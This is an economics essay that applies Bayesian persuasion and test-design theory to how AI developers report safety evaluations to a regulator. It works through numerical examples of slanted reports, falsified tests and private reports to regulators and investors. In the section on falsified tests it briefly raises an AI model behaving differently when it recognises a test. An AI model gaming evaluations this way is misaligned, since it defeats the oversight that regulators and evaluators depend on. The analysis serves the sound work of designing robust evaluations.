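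If the weights equal the prior, this is Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem, and its solution maximises the developer's overall release rate. If all the weight is on safe models, every pair from (1, 0) to (1, 7/27) is equally good, so a developer that cared only about getting its safe models released would have no reason to prefer the rule that maximises the overall release rate to full disclosure.

Doval and Smolin count only the types' payoffs, not the observer's. Every type can gain from a rule while the observer gains nothing. At (1, 7/27), for example, both types do better than under silence, but the regulator's expected payoff is zero. A regulator may therefore be right to refuse a rule that is efficient in their sense.

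The regulator wants to maximise 0.7S − 2.7H, which puts a negative weight on hazardous models. Allowing negative weights extends the method to the rest of the set's boundary, and here it selects (1, 0). Any objective that favours releasing safe models and opposes releasing hazardous ones would select the same point. With two types, one threshold and a free choice of rule, the regulator faces no trade-off between the two kinds of error, and the theorem adds little to the ceilings that Bayes's rule gave directly.

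The Bayes welfare set becomes more useful when the regulator faces a constraint. In an extension of the marketplace example, Doval and Smolin let sellers stay offline if the rating system offers them too little, so the platform has to guarantee each type a minimum payoff. A voluntary testing scheme for AI could face the same problem. Suppose a developer already knows its model's type and could get a payoff of 0.2 by taking the model elsewhere. To keep hazardous models in the scheme, the regulator has to release them at least 20 percent of the time. The best pair for the regulator is then (1, 0.2), which gives it a payoff of 0.7 − 0.54 = 0.16, compared with 0.70 under full disclosure.

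If the outside option were worth more than 7/27, no rule could keep hazardous models in the scheme, because the regulator would not act on the reports needed to keep them there. The regulator may prefer a weaker scheme that includes these models if they can do as much harm outside it. Otherwise, it would do better to require full disclosure and let their developers leave.

### Truth drift

The adjusted payoff also shows why reports tend to move beliefs toward the truth. Suppose a hazardous model's payoff is q, the posterior probability that it is hazardous. Its adjusted value is q² / 0.3. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, and q averages 0.3, so the average of q² / 0.3 is at least 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.3. The expected posterior probability of hazard for a hazardous model is therefore at least the prior. The same argument works for any type under any rule. Doval and Smolin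 call this result truth drift.

The size of the drift follows from the same algebra:

expected posterior of the true type = prior + (variance of that posterior / prior),

where the variance is taken over all models. Silence produces no variance and no drift.

Under the developer's best rule, the posterior is 0.1 with probability 7/9 and 1 with probability 2/9, so its variance is 0.14. If the model is hazardous, the formula gives an average posterior of 0.3 + 0.14 / 0.3, or about 0.767. Direct calculation gives the same value, 7/27 × 0.1 + 20/27 × 1 = 20.7/27. If the model is safe, the regulator's average probability that it is safe rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.9. So even a rule designed to get as many models released as possible moves the regulator toward the truth on average, for both types.

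Doval and Smolin prove the same for events that the type helps predict but doesn't determine. Suppose a released model causes a serious incident with probability 0.5 if it is hazardous and 0.02 if it is safe. If every model were released, the prior probability of an incident would be 0.15 + 0.014 = 0.164. Under the developer's best rule, the regulator's probability of an incident after reading the report averages about 0.36 among the models that would cause one if released.

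Truth drift offers limited protection, because a regulator's belief can move toward the truth and still be on the wrong side of the threshold for a decision. In the earlier example of an untested hazard, a "no concern" report raises the probability of that hazard from 0.05 to 0.067. For a model that has the hazard, this brings the regulator's belief closer to the truth, but the regulator still permits release.

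Drift can also make disclosure attractive when payoffs are concave, which would normally count against it. Doval and Smolin give an example with two types, where μ is the probability the observer assigns to the second. The first type gets 3 − 2μ − μ² and the second gets 4μ − μ². If the types are equally likely, each gets 1.75 under silence and 3 under full disclosure, because the gain from being recognised outweighs the loss from more variable beliefs. An AI regulator could try to create such payoffs by setting release conditions that suit each kind of model, so that developers gain from accurate reports. That would be difficult for a model so dangerous that the only suitable response is a ban.

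### Three kinds of model

With more than two types, a rule can help one type in ways that a safe-or-hazardous example can't show. Doval and Smolin illustrate this with three equally likely types of loan applicant, whose chances of repaying are 0, 0.5 and 1. These numbers can also serve as safety scores for three types of AI model. If the developer can't predict how strict the regulator will be, and thinks the minimum score for release is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then a model's chance of release equals the score the regulator expects it to have.

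Under these assumptions, every rule gives the same overall release rate, 0.5, because expected scores average to the prior score. A developer that cares only about its overall rate therefore gains nothing from any rule. But a rule can raise one type's chance of release by lowering another's.

Full disclosure gives the worst type an expected score of 0, and silence gives it 0.5. If there were only two types, scored 0 and 1, no rule could give it more than silence does. With three types, Doval and Smolin show in Proposition 3 that a type gets its highest expected score under what they call a noisy-priority policy, which pairs it separately with every type at or above some score and reveals everything else.

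Here the rule needs only two grades. The best models always get an A and the middle ones always get a B. The worst models get a B with probability a and an A otherwise. The regulator expects a score of 0.5 / (1 + a) after a B and 1 / (2 − a) after an A, so the worst type expects

0.5a / (1 + a) + (1 − a) / (2 − a).

Adding more of the worst models to a grade lowers its value for those already there. The best split equalises the gain from adding a little more to either grade, so 0.5 / (1 + a)² = 1 / (2 − a)², which gives a = 3√2 − 4, or about 0.243. The worst models therefore get an A about 76 percent of the time, and their expected score is 1 − √2/3, or about 0.529.

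This is more than the 0.5 they would get from silence or from always posing as the best type, and more than the 0.25 they would get from always posing as the middle type. Separate pairings do better because, as Doval and Smolin explain, a report that pools several types spreads the reputation of the better ones across all the others, whereas in a pair only one other type benefits.

The worst type's gain lowers the other types' expected scores. The middle type's falls from 0.5 under full disclosure to about 0.402, and the best type's falls from 1 to about 0.569. On average, the regulator now expects less of the middle models than of the worst ones.

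The next table shows how this happens. Each row gives the regulator's average beliefs when the model is of the type on the left.

| True type | Average probability of worst | Average probability of middle | Average probability of best | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (score 0) | 0.374 | 0.195 | 0.431 | 0.529 |
| Middle (score 0.5) | 0.195 | 0.805 | 0 | 0.402 |
| Best (score 1) | 0.431 | 0 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

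Theorem 3 describes every table of this kind that a disclosure rule can produce. When each row is multiplied by the prior probability of its type, the result must be a completely positive matrix, which is a sum of products of non-negative vectors with their own transposes. Each row of this matrix must also sum to the prior probability of its type. Each report contributes one product to the sum, made from the posterior that the report creates. Multiplying the original table by the list of scores gives the expected scores in the last column.

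In the table, the regulator gives the worst model a 0.431 chance of being the best, on average, and gives the best model the same chance of being the worst. These two numbers have to match because the priors are equal. A bad model can gain from resembling a good one only if the regulator suspects the good one to the same extent. Every number on the diagonal is above 1/3, as truth drift requires.

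A set of scores can therefore average 0.5 and still be impossible. Swapping the scores of the best and worst models would keep the average, but it would require the regulator to be certain of the wrong type every time. For up to four types, a matrix meets the condition if it is symmetric, has no negative entries and is positive semidefinite, which software can check. With five or more types, some matrices pass these checks but no disclosure rule produces them.

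A reporter hostile to the best type could apply the rule in reverse, pairing that type separately with each of the worse ones. This could lower its expected score to √2/3, or about 0.471, which is less than it would get if the reporter disclosed nothing. This might matter if a developer's rival had a say in how an evaluator groups test results.

A developer with the worst type of model can get at most 0.529. If it openly chose this rule after learning the type, the choice could reveal that type. Doval and Smolin note that economists have studied this problem, in which an informed party commits to a rule only after learning its type. They add that the Bayes welfare set contains the payoffs such a study has to compare.

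### What the set leaves out

A profile records how each type fares in one decision, but very different belief distributions can have the same profile. For example, at least two rules produce the profile (0.5, 0), under which half of safe models and no hazardous ones are released.

- *Grouping.* The developer proves that half of the safe models are safe and gives every other model the same report.
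- *Coin flip.* The developer flips a coin for each model. On heads it publishes the type, and on tails it publishes nothing.

| Rule | Belief distribution | Safe models released | Hazardous models released | Hazardous models at a posterior of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | 0 with probability 0.35; 6/13 (about 0.46) with probability 0.65 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 0 with probability 0.35; 0.3 with probability 0.50; 1 with probability 0.15 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

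Both distributions average to 0.3, and the regulator blocks every model whose posterior is above 0. The rules are equivalent for the release decision, but they differ for an agency that orders developers to secure a model against theft once the probability of hazard reaches 0.9. That agency would act on half of the hazardous models under the coin-flip rule and on none under grouping.

The difference can also affect the regulator if more evidence arrives later. After the coin-flip rule, the regulator assigns a blocked safe model a 0.3 probability of being hazardous. Lowering that to 0.1 takes evidence about 3.9 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a hazardous one. After grouping, the probability is 0.46, and lowering it to 0.1 takes evidence about twice as strong.

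So Doval and Smolin give a regulator a usable answer if it can state its decision, its prior and the payoffs in advance. A regulator that is unsure how it will use a report should not treat two rules with the same profile as interchangeable, but it could include more decisions in the profile. Theorem 1's proof also works with several payoffs for each type, so the release rates and the 0.9 trigger could go into one profile of four numbers. That profile would separate the two rules, although some other rules would still share a profile. Each extra decision adds a dimension for every type, so the set soon has too many dimensions to draw.

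The alternative is to work directly with each type's distribution of posteriors. Doval and Smolin credit two groups with characterising these distributions: Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in the 2021 working paper *Feasible Joint Distributions of Posteriors*, and Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy. The second group's *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) is mainly about several readers with private reports, but it also gives the condition for one reader. Each type's distribution must equal the overall distribution reweighted by the ratio of that type's posterior probability to its prior probability, and the overall distribution must average to the prior. The truth-adjusted payoff applies the same ratio to payoffs instead of probabilities.

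With two types, the distribution of posteriors for one type determines both the overall distribution and the other type's. Under grouping, every hazardous model gets a posterior of 6/13. The overall probability of that posterior must then be 0.3 / (6/13) = 0.65, and the remaining 0.35 can only be at 0, the one belief that no hazardous model can produce. With three or more types, one type's distribution may not be enough, because it omits the beliefs produced by reports that rule that type out.

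Arieli and colleagues' condition also suggests a way to audit a disclosure rule after the fact. Among models whose reports led the regulator to assign a 0.1 probability of hazard, about one in ten should be hazardous. If experience after release showed which models were hazardous, the regulator could check the actual share. A share well above one in ten, over enough models, would mean that the prior was wrong or that the developer had not followed its stated rule. This experience would cover only the models that the regulator let through, so auditing the unfavourable reports would require further testing of the models it had blocked.

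## The limits set by the test itself

The developer's best rule gives "no concern" to every safe model and to 7 in 27 hazardous ones. Following it requires a test that catches the other 20 and never flags a safe model. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) notes that work on Bayesian persuasion usually assumes every experiment is feasible. Real evaluations of AI models miss some hazardous models and flag some safe ones.

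Suppose the only evidence comes from a test that flags 80 percent of hazardous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Its pass rates match the "no concern" rates under the fairly strict rule in the first table, so the regulator's probability of hazard is 0.087 after a pass and 0.774 after a fail. The developer can word its report as it likes, but it knows only whether the model passed.

### Garbling and Blackwell's ordering

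A report is a garbling of a test result if someone who saw only the result, and perhaps tossed a coin, could have written it. Leaving out a run, rounding a score and merging two grades are all garblings. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) define the idea with tables of probabilities. One table gives the chance of each result for each type, a second gives the chance of each report after each result, and multiplying them gives the chance of each report for each type. If the developer writes "no concern" after a share a of passes and a share b of fails, a safe model gets that report with probability S and a hazardous one with probability H, where

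S = 0.9a + 0.1b and H = 0.2a + 0.8b.

The type does not appear in the second table. The developer cannot tell a safe model that failed from a hazardous one that failed, so it has to treat them alike.

In David Blackwell's ordering, one test is more informative than another if every decision maker would do at least as well with it, whatever the decision and the prior. Blackwell proved in 1951 that this holds exactly when the second test is a garbling of the first. One direction is easy to prove, because anyone with the raw result can garble it privately and then act as they would have acted on the garbled result. A regulator therefore never does worse with the raw result of a given test than with the developer's account of it.

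Many pairs of tests have no ranking. One such pair is the running test and a second test that catches only half of hazardous models but never flags a safe one. A pass on the second test leaves the probability of hazard at 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.176, which is too high for release, so a regulator deciding on release would want the first. An agency that acts only when it is at least 90 percent sure of a hazard would want the second, because only a fail on that test proves the model is hazardous.

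Blackwell's theorem can also be stated in terms of beliefs. A merged report leaves the regulator with a weighted average of the original beliefs, so garbling makes beliefs less spread out without changing their overall average. Economists call the resulting distribution a mean-preserving contraction. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) states that reports based on a given signal can produce any mean-preserving contraction of that signal's belief distribution, but no other distribution.

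If a test has two possible results, a report can produce any beliefs that average to 0.3 and each lie between 0.087 and 0.774. With more possible results, meeting the equivalent requirements is not enough. Suppose the developer runs the test twice and the errors are independent. After seeing both results, the regulator's belief is 0.021 if the model passes twice (probability 0.579), 0.432 if it passes once and fails once (0.222), and 0.965 if it fails twice (0.199). A report that left the regulator at 0.021 about 70 percent of the time and at 0.965 otherwise would satisfy Bayes plausibility, but no one could write it from these results, because a belief of 0.021 requires two passes and only 57.9 percent of models pass twice.

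Arieli and colleagues study chains in which each party sees only what the previous one passed on, much as an evaluator's findings might go through a developer before they reach a regulator. Each party's belief distribution is a contraction of the one before, so no later editor can restore information that an earlier one removed. Adding a second editor can still help the original sender in some cases, because the first editor may pass on information it would otherwise have blurred if blurring it would lead the second to blur it further.

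### How far the developer can slant the test

The regulator permits release after "no concern" only if 2.7H is at most 0.7S. The developer should report every pass as "no concern", so a = 1, and then add as many fails as the regulator will tolerate:

2.7(0.2 + 0.8b) = 0.7(0.9 + 0.1b), which gives b = 0.09 / 2.09, or about 0.043.

So the developer can mix about 4.3 percent of the fails in with the passes.

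| What the regulator sees | Safe models released | Hazardous models released | All models released | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test result | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.09 |
| Developer's best report of this test | 90.4% | 23.4% | 70.3% | 0 |
| Developer's best rule with any signal | 100% | 25.9% | 77.8% | 0 |

Slanting raises the developer's release rate by slightly more than one percentage point and removes all of the test's value to the regulator. That value, shown in the last column, would stay at zero even for a much better test, because the developer would again mix in worse results until the regulator was indifferent. Money spent on a more accurate test would benefit the developer by raising its release rate towards 77.8 percent. The regulator would benefit only if it also obtained the raw results or could hold to a stricter threshold.

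The regulator would gain nothing from a coarser test either. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (2019) analyses a designer who limits how informative a sender's signal can be, which leaves the receiver better off in some problems. Here, however, a limit would not change the developer's aim.

Kamenica and Gentzkow anticipate the objection that real senders have imperfect evidence. They redefine the type as the outcome of the most informative signal the sender can generate, so the sender only decides how much to garble it. In the example, the types become "passed" and "failed", with priors of 0.69 and 0.31. The regulator releases a model if the probability that it failed is at most 0.019, the level at which the probability of hazard reaches 0.1. Putting 0.019 and 0.31 into the earlier formula for the ceiling on hazardous models gives 0.043 again, now as a ceiling on failed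 models.

The same move makes Doval and Smolin's theorem usable with a real test. Their Bayes welfare set covers every possible information structure, including ones that no evaluator could build. For passed and failed models, the set is a triangle of release rates with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.043). The equations for S and H turn these into rates for safe and hazardous models: (0, 0), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.904, 0.234). The new triangle has less than an eighth of the area of the original triangle for safe and hazardous models, and it excludes the regulator's preferred corner, where every safe model is released and no hazardous one is. However the developer reports this test, the regulator will release hazardous models at least two-ninths as often as safe ones, if it releases any.

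An imperfect test also makes a failing result less conclusive. If the developer could choose any signal, the regulator would block only models it knew to be hazardous, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender using its best signal never wants to gather more evidence afterwards. With the test in the running example, a result of "concern" raises the probability of hazard only to 0.774, and the regulator blocks nearly a tenth of safe models. A developer whose model fails therefore has a good reason to test it again. If errors are independent, three passes in a row would lower the probability of hazard to about 0.036.

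### Thresholds that no report can reach

Suppose the regulator's threshold is 0.05 instead of 0.1. The developer then cannot obtain release with any report of a single run of this test, because no mixture of passes and fails can lower the regulator's belief below 0.087.

A pass on this test has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, which is too low to reduce the odds of hazard from 3:7 to 1:19. That reduction requires a ratio of at least 57/7, or about 8.1. The next table shows how well a test that flags 10 percent of safe models must perform to meet each threshold.

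| Release threshold | Highest release rate with any signal | Highest release rate with the running test | Share of hazardous models a test must catch for any release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.7% | 0% | 97.9% |
| 0.05 | 73.7% | 0% | 88.9% |
| 0.10 | 77.8% | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.20 | 87.5% | 82.6% | 47.5% |

Reducing false alarms would do little for a cautious regulator, because the test in the running example misses a fifth of hazardous models. Even if it never flagged a safe model, the probability of hazard after a pass would still be 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.079.

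Two independent runs would be enough, because a model that passes both has a 0.021 probability of being hazardous. The developer could then win release for up to 62 percent of models at a threshold of 0.05. But repeated runs of an AI evaluation are unlikely to be independent. If a test misses a hazard because nobody thought of the right prompt or tool, it will probably miss it on the second run too. In the extreme case, where every model gets the same result each time, the second run adds no information, and the developer would need a different test to bring the regulator's estimate below 0.087.

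The limit also affects a regulator that wants to commit to a strict threshold. When the developer could choose any signal, committing to a threshold of 0.05 raised the regulator's expected payoff from 0 to 0.37. With the running test, the same commitment blocks every model and leaves the payoff at 0. The strictest threshold that still allows any release is 0.087. At that level the developer cannot mix in any fails, and the regulator gets 0.09, the full value of the raw result. A regulator therefore has to know how good the available tests are before choosing a threshold, because one that is too strict blocks safe models as well.

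### A test that detects less than it seems to

Evaluators may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that a model has. Suppose the test really flags only 50 percent of hazardous models, still flags 10 percent of safe ones, and the regulator knows this. After a pass, the probability of hazard is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 0.192.

After a fail, the probability is about 0.682. Both probabilities are above 0.1, so the regulator blocks every model, and rewording the results cannot change that.

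The weak test is a garbling of the stronger one. Someone could imitate it by running the 80 percent test and reporting 38.6 percent of the fails as passes and 4.3 percent of the passes as fails. The regulator would learn exactly as much from this distorted report as from an honest report of the weak test. When an evaluation is half-hearted, the information is lost during testing, so a rule requiring honest publication can't prevent the loss.

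Ball and Espín-Sánchez separate these two kinds of control in *Experimental Persuasion*. They compare two senders who choose from a limited set of experiments, one who must let the receiver see the outcome and one who can commit to garbling it first. A developer that must show the outcome could still adjust how hard its evaluators try. Letting the detection rate fall from 80 to 76.7 percent would raise releases from 69 to 70 percent, almost as many as the best garbling achieves, but at any lower rate releases would fall to zero.

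So a developer facing an informed regulator has a strong interest in tests that are good enough, and some interest in tests that are no better than that. The interest in good enough tests disappears if the regulator doesn't know about the weakness, because it would still treat a pass as if it meant 0.087.

### Falsified tests

A developer might also interfere with what goes into a test. The leading example in Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Test Design under Falsification* (2022) is car manufacturers' use of "defeat devices", which made vehicles run cleaner during official emissions tests than on the road. In their model, a designer acting for the regulator commits to a test, and an agent who always wants approval can pay to make one type look like another. An AI model might falsify its own results by behaving differently when it recognises a test, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated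 Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluators need to allow for this.

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that every test is uninformative if falsification is free and the regulator cannot observe it. Any developer would make its model produce whichever result most often leads to release. In the running example, the regulator's belief would stay at 0.3 and it would block everything, even with a test that would be perfect without tampering.

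A cost of falsification, such as an expected fine, restores some information. Take that otherwise perfect test and suppose that passing off a hazardous model as safe costs the developer c, where release is worth 1. The developer will cheat if looking safe raises a model's chance of release by more than c. The regulator could narrow this gap by releasing some hazardous-looking models, but releasing each percentage point of them would lower its payoff nearly four times as much as blocking a percentage point of safe ones. For c below 1, its best test therefore clears safe-looking models with probability c and never clears hazardous-looking ones, for an expected payoff of 0.7c. If c is 0.5, half of all safe models stay blocked solely to make cheating unprofitable. Perez-Richet and Skreta find a similar result in their model with a continuum of types, where the best test rejects some types that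 meet the standard when the cost of falsification is low.

Now suppose the regulator can detect how often the developer falsifies, but not for which models. With a perfect pass-fail test and a cost below 1, the developer disguises hazardous models until a pass leaves the regulator indifferent. Perez-Richet and Skreta observe that the developer would have designed this outcome for itself. In the example, the developer disguises 7/27 of hazardous models, so the perfect test produces the developer's best rule from the theory without tests, and the regulator's payoff is zero.

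They then show that a third grade can make the developer's own cheating costly to it. With their formula and the example's numbers, and falsification free, the test would work as follows:

- "Clear" goes to 10/11 of safe models.
- "Borderline" goes to the other 1/11 of safe models and to about 2.4 percent of hazardous ones, which puts the probability of hazard at exactly 0.1.
- "Concern" goes to all other hazardous models.

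The regulator releases the first two groups. If the developer disguises any hazardous models, the regulator's belief that a "borderline" model is hazardous rises above 0.1, and the regulator blocks that whole group, including the safe models. Even the best amount of cheating gives the developer a release rate of 70.7 percent, the same as honesty, so the developer has no reason to cheat. The regulator's expected payoff is about 0.64, close to the 0.70 from full disclosure.

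The best test of this kind has a continuous range of grades and always secures at least half of the full-information payoff. The demanding assumption for AI is that the regulator learns how much falsification took place. The test must also separate the two types perfectly before any falsification.

Spreading a test over time does not remove the problem. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), a principal keeps an agent on probation and chooses a new test at each moment. A bad agent sees which test it faces and can then spend resources to mimic a good agent. The need to deter this manipulation limits how intensively the principal can test. A principal that cannot commit to future tests either reaches the right decision after a wasteful delay or decides at once and risks getting it wrong.

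## A regulator with its own evidence, and several audiences

So far, the regulator has known only what it could infer about the model from the developer's report. A government with access to the model before release can also run its own test, and the developer must then persuade a regulator that already has evidence the developer doesn't control. Developers may also give the government, the public and investors different accounts of the same results. A method based on actions instead of beliefs can handle both complications.

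### Bayes correlated equilibrium

*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) examines which combinations of types and actions could arise if the players received some further information, of whatever kind. One can find them by imagining a mediator who knows the model's type and everything the players know, and who privately recommends an action to each player. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) stresses that this mediator is a metaphor, useful only for describing what extra information could lead to.

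A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of types and actions that meets two conditions.

- *Consistency.* Each type occurs as often as the prior requires. In the running example, 30 percent of models are hazardous, whatever the mediator recommends.
- *Obedience.* A player who receives a recommendation, and uses Bayes's rule to work out what it implies, has no better action than the recommended one.

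In the release example, let S and H again be the release probabilities of safe and hazardous models. Consistency holds automatically, because S applies to the 70 percent of models that are safe and H to the 30 percent that are hazardous. Obedience gives one condition for each recommendation:

0.7S − 2.7H ≥ 0 (the regulator is willing to release when told to), and

0.7(1 − S) − 2.7(1 − H) ≤ 0 (the regulator is willing to block when told to).

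The condition on blocking rearranges to 0.7S − 2.7H ≥ −2, which holds whenever the condition on release does. The developer wants to maximise its release rate, 0.7S + 0.3H. This problem is a linear programme because the objective and all the conditions are linear in the unknowns, and standard software can solve much larger ones. The permitted pairs form the same triangle as the Bayes welfare set, and the developer's best point is again (1, 7/27).

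The methods agree because each recommendation leaves the regulator with one posterior. Obedience requires this posterior to lie in the range where the recommended action is best, and consistency requires the posteriors to average to the prior. Doval and Eilat (2023) write out this link for a single decision maker in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*.

They also consider an analyst who sees how often a decision maker takes each action, but not for which types. Suppose an outsider knows only that the regulator releases 70 percent of models. Under the conditions above, the outsider can infer that it releases between 0 and 23.3 percent of hazardous models. If the regulator released more than 77.8 percent of all models in the long run, it would have to be either not applying this prior and these payoffs or misreading its information.

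Once the regulator has evidence of its own, the posterior that a report produces no longer determines the regulator's action. The same report might lead to release if the regulator's test went well and to blocking if it went badly. The problem is still a linear programme, but with more unknowns.

### What the regulator's own test guarantees

Suppose the regulator has the test from the previous section, which flags 80 percent of hazardous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Without a report from the developer, the regulator would release the models that pass and get the same value as from the raw result, 0.09 (0.63 gained on safe models minus 0.54 lost on hazardous ones).

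Now let the developer add a report, and suppose it can see the test result before writing it. There are four unknowns: the release probabilities s₁ and h₁ for safe and hazardous models that passed, and s₂ and h₂ for those that failed. The regulator must be willing to follow each recommendation given the result it has seen. Two of the four obedience conditions matter:

- After a pass, 0.63s₁ − 0.54h₁ ≥ 0.09. The regulator would release by default, so the developer must give it a good enough reason to block.
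- After a fail, 0.07s₂ − 2.16h₂ ≥ 0. The regulator would block by default, so the developer must give it a good enough reason to release.

To get as many hazardous models released as possible, the developer recommends release for every model that passed, so s₁ = h₁ = 1. It also recommends release for every safe model that failed and for 0.07 / 2.16, or about 3.2 percent, of the hazardous ones that failed. The overall release rate for hazardous models is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.032 ≈ 0.226, compared with 0.259 when the regulator had no test.

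The regulator's test also protects safe models. Without it, silence was enough to get every model blocked. Now someone who wanted to keep safe models off the market, such as a rival with influence over the report, would have to spread doubt about models that had passed. The most effective way is to give the same bad report to all the hazardous models that passed and six-sevenths of the safe models that passed. This puts the probability of hazard in that group at 0.1, where obedience allows the regulator to block. The other seventh of the safe models that passed are still released, so the release rate for safe models cannot fall below 0.9 / 7, or about 0.129.

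Adding the two conditions gives 0.7S − 2.7H ≥ 0.09. The left-hand side is the regulator's expected payoff, so no additional report can push it below 0.09, the value of the test on its own. The attainable pairs form a smaller triangle with corners at about (0.129, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.226), and its sloping edge is parallel to the old one. The regulator gets at least 0.09 because it holds the result itself, whereas its payoff was zero in the previous section, where the developer ran the same test and controlled the report.

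The next table varies the share of hazardous models that the regulator's test detects. Every test flags 10 percent of safe models.

| Hazardous models the regulator's test detects | Payoff the regulator is sure of | Lowest release rate for safe models | Highest release rate for hazardous models | Highest overall release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0% | 25.9% | 77.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 25.9% | 77.8% |
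| 80% | 0.09 | 12.9% | 22.6% | 76.8% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 51.4% | 12.6% | 73.8% |
| 95% | 0.495 | 70.7% | 7.6% | 72.3% |

The 50 percent test makes no difference here, because the regulator would block after either result. Bergemann and Morris similarly find, in an investment example, that a player's own information limits the designer only once it is strong enough to change what the player would do unaided. In the release example, this takes a detection rate above 76.7 percent. Above that rate, the regulator's guarantee rises by 0.027 with each additional percentage point of detection, so a government that can afford only a weak test may benefit little until it improves the test considerably.

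These limits hold for information from any source, including leaks, journalists and other laboratories, as long as the regulator understands how that information came about.

### Why more information leaves fewer outcomes

The shrinking triangle is a case of a general theorem. Bergemann and Morris show that, in every decision problem with a single decision maker, initial information that is better in Blackwell's sense either shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria or leaves it unchanged, as the 50 percent test did. If one test is not better than another in this sense, then in some decision problem it allows an equilibrium that the other rules out.

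*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) explains why a receiver's own information limits the sender. A poorly informed receiver puts the sender at no disadvantage, because the sender can supply whatever information is missing. But the sender cannot take away what the receiver already knows, and each extra piece of knowledge gives the receiver another reason not to follow the sender's recommendation.

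"More information" is harder to define with several players, because each player also cares what the others know. Bergemann and Morris use an ordering called individual sufficiency. Roughly, one information structure ranks above another if each player's information under the first makes that player's information under the second redundant, both for judging the type and for judging what the others have seen. Comparing the players' pooled information would give a different ordering.

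### When the developer cannot see the regulator's result

A developer that can see the regulator's result can also ignore it, so it can achieve any outcome available to a developer that can't see the result. The ceiling of 22.6 percent applies to both.

A developer that doesn't know the regulator's result does noticeably worse. Suppose its report depends only on the model's type, and the regulator combines the report with its own result. The regulator will release a model that passed its test if the report alone leaves the probability of hazard, p, at 1/3 or lower. It will release a model that failed only if the report alone brings p down to 1/73 or lower. The developer's expected payoff is 1 for p up to 1/73, 0.9 − 0.7p for p between 1/73 and 1/3, and 0 above 1/3. Concavifying this payoff function gives the developer's best reporting rule.

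That rule is close to full disclosure. Every safe model and about 3.2 percent of hazardous models get a good report, so a good report is credible enough to override a failing result on the regulator's test.

| Regulator's evidence | Highest release rate for hazardous models | Overall release rate the developer would choose | Regulator's payoff at that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report only | 25.9% | 77.8% | 0 |
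| Report and own test, developer sees the result | 22.6% | 76.8% | 0.09 |
| Report and own test, developer does not see the result | 20.4% | 71.0% | 0.61 |
| Own test only | 20.0% | 69.0% | 0.09 |

In this example, the regulator gains far more from hiding the result until the developer has reported than from the test itself. The order of publication may therefore matter. In one example from Bergemann and Morris, a bank regulator (the sender) cannot suppress what a depositor (the receiver) reads in the newspapers, but can adapt its announcement to it. A developer could likewise adapt its report to a government test result published beforehand.

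The figure of 0.61 is sensitive to small changes, though. Another rule would get 70.1 percent of models released, less than a percentage point below the developer's best, but leave the regulator with a payoff of only 0.09. If the regulator's test flagged 5 percent of safe models instead of 10, the developer would switch to a rule of that kind, and the regulator's payoff would fall to 0.125. The better test would make the regulator worse off because the regulator would release more safe models without the developer's help, so the developer's report would no longer need to be as convincing. Hiding the result cannot leave the regulator with less than the value of its own test, but any gain above that value depends on the developer's incentives.

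Hiding the regulator's result from the developer also works only if the developer cannot guess it. If both sides use similar tests that make the same mistakes, the developer can run its own test and predict what the regulator will find. A developer that predicts the result perfectly is in the same position as one that has seen it.

The developer could instead ask the regulator what it found and tailor the report to the answer. The regulator would answer truthfully only if it did not expect to get a more useful report by lying. Bergemann and Morris show that with one player (here the regulator), two types and two actions, asking adds nothing to what a single untailored report can achieve. If the regulator has a third action, which might be a restricted release, asking lets the developer reach some additional outcomes, though still fewer than if it could see the regulator's information directly.

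### Private reports to different audiences

Suppose the ability that makes a model hazardous is also one that investors would pay for, such as skill at finding flaws in software. Investors also start with a prior of 0.3, and will fund the developer if they think the model is at least 50 percent likely to have this ability. The regulator still allows release only if it thinks that probability is 10 percent or less. The developer would therefore like investors to think the model has the ability and the regulator to think it doesn't.

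One public report can never do this, because both audiences would hold the same belief. Private reports can. For every 100 models, the developer could arrange the following:

- For 30 safe models and 7.8 hazardous ones, the regulator gets a good safety report and investors get a promising capability report.
- For the other 40 safe models, the regulator gets the good safety report and investors learn that the ability is absent.
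- For the other 22.2 hazardous models, the regulator learns of the hazard and investors get the promising report.

After a good safety report, the regulator's probability of hazard is 7.8 / 77.8, or 0.1. After a promising report, investors put it at 30 / 60, or 0.5. Both audiences reason correctly from what they have seen, and the developer gets both release and funding for 37.8 percent of models.

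No pair of private reports does better. Investors need a promising report to cover at least as many hazardous models as safe ones, so it can cover at most 30 safe models. The regulator's threshold limits the number of hazardous models released to 7.8.

The arrangement works only if the audiences don't learn from each other. Once the regulator's decision is public, an investor with a promising report knows that the model also got a good safety report, and lowers the probability from 0.5 to 7.8 / 37.8, or about 0.21. Developers could try to raise the money before the decision. Otherwise they would have to redesign both reports, which would be less successful.

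| What the audiences can see | Highest chance of winning release and funding together |
|---|---|
| Each sees only its own report | 37.8% |
| The regulator also sees the investors' report | 33.3% |
| Investors also see whether the regulator released the model | 15.6% |
| Everyone sees both reports | 0% |

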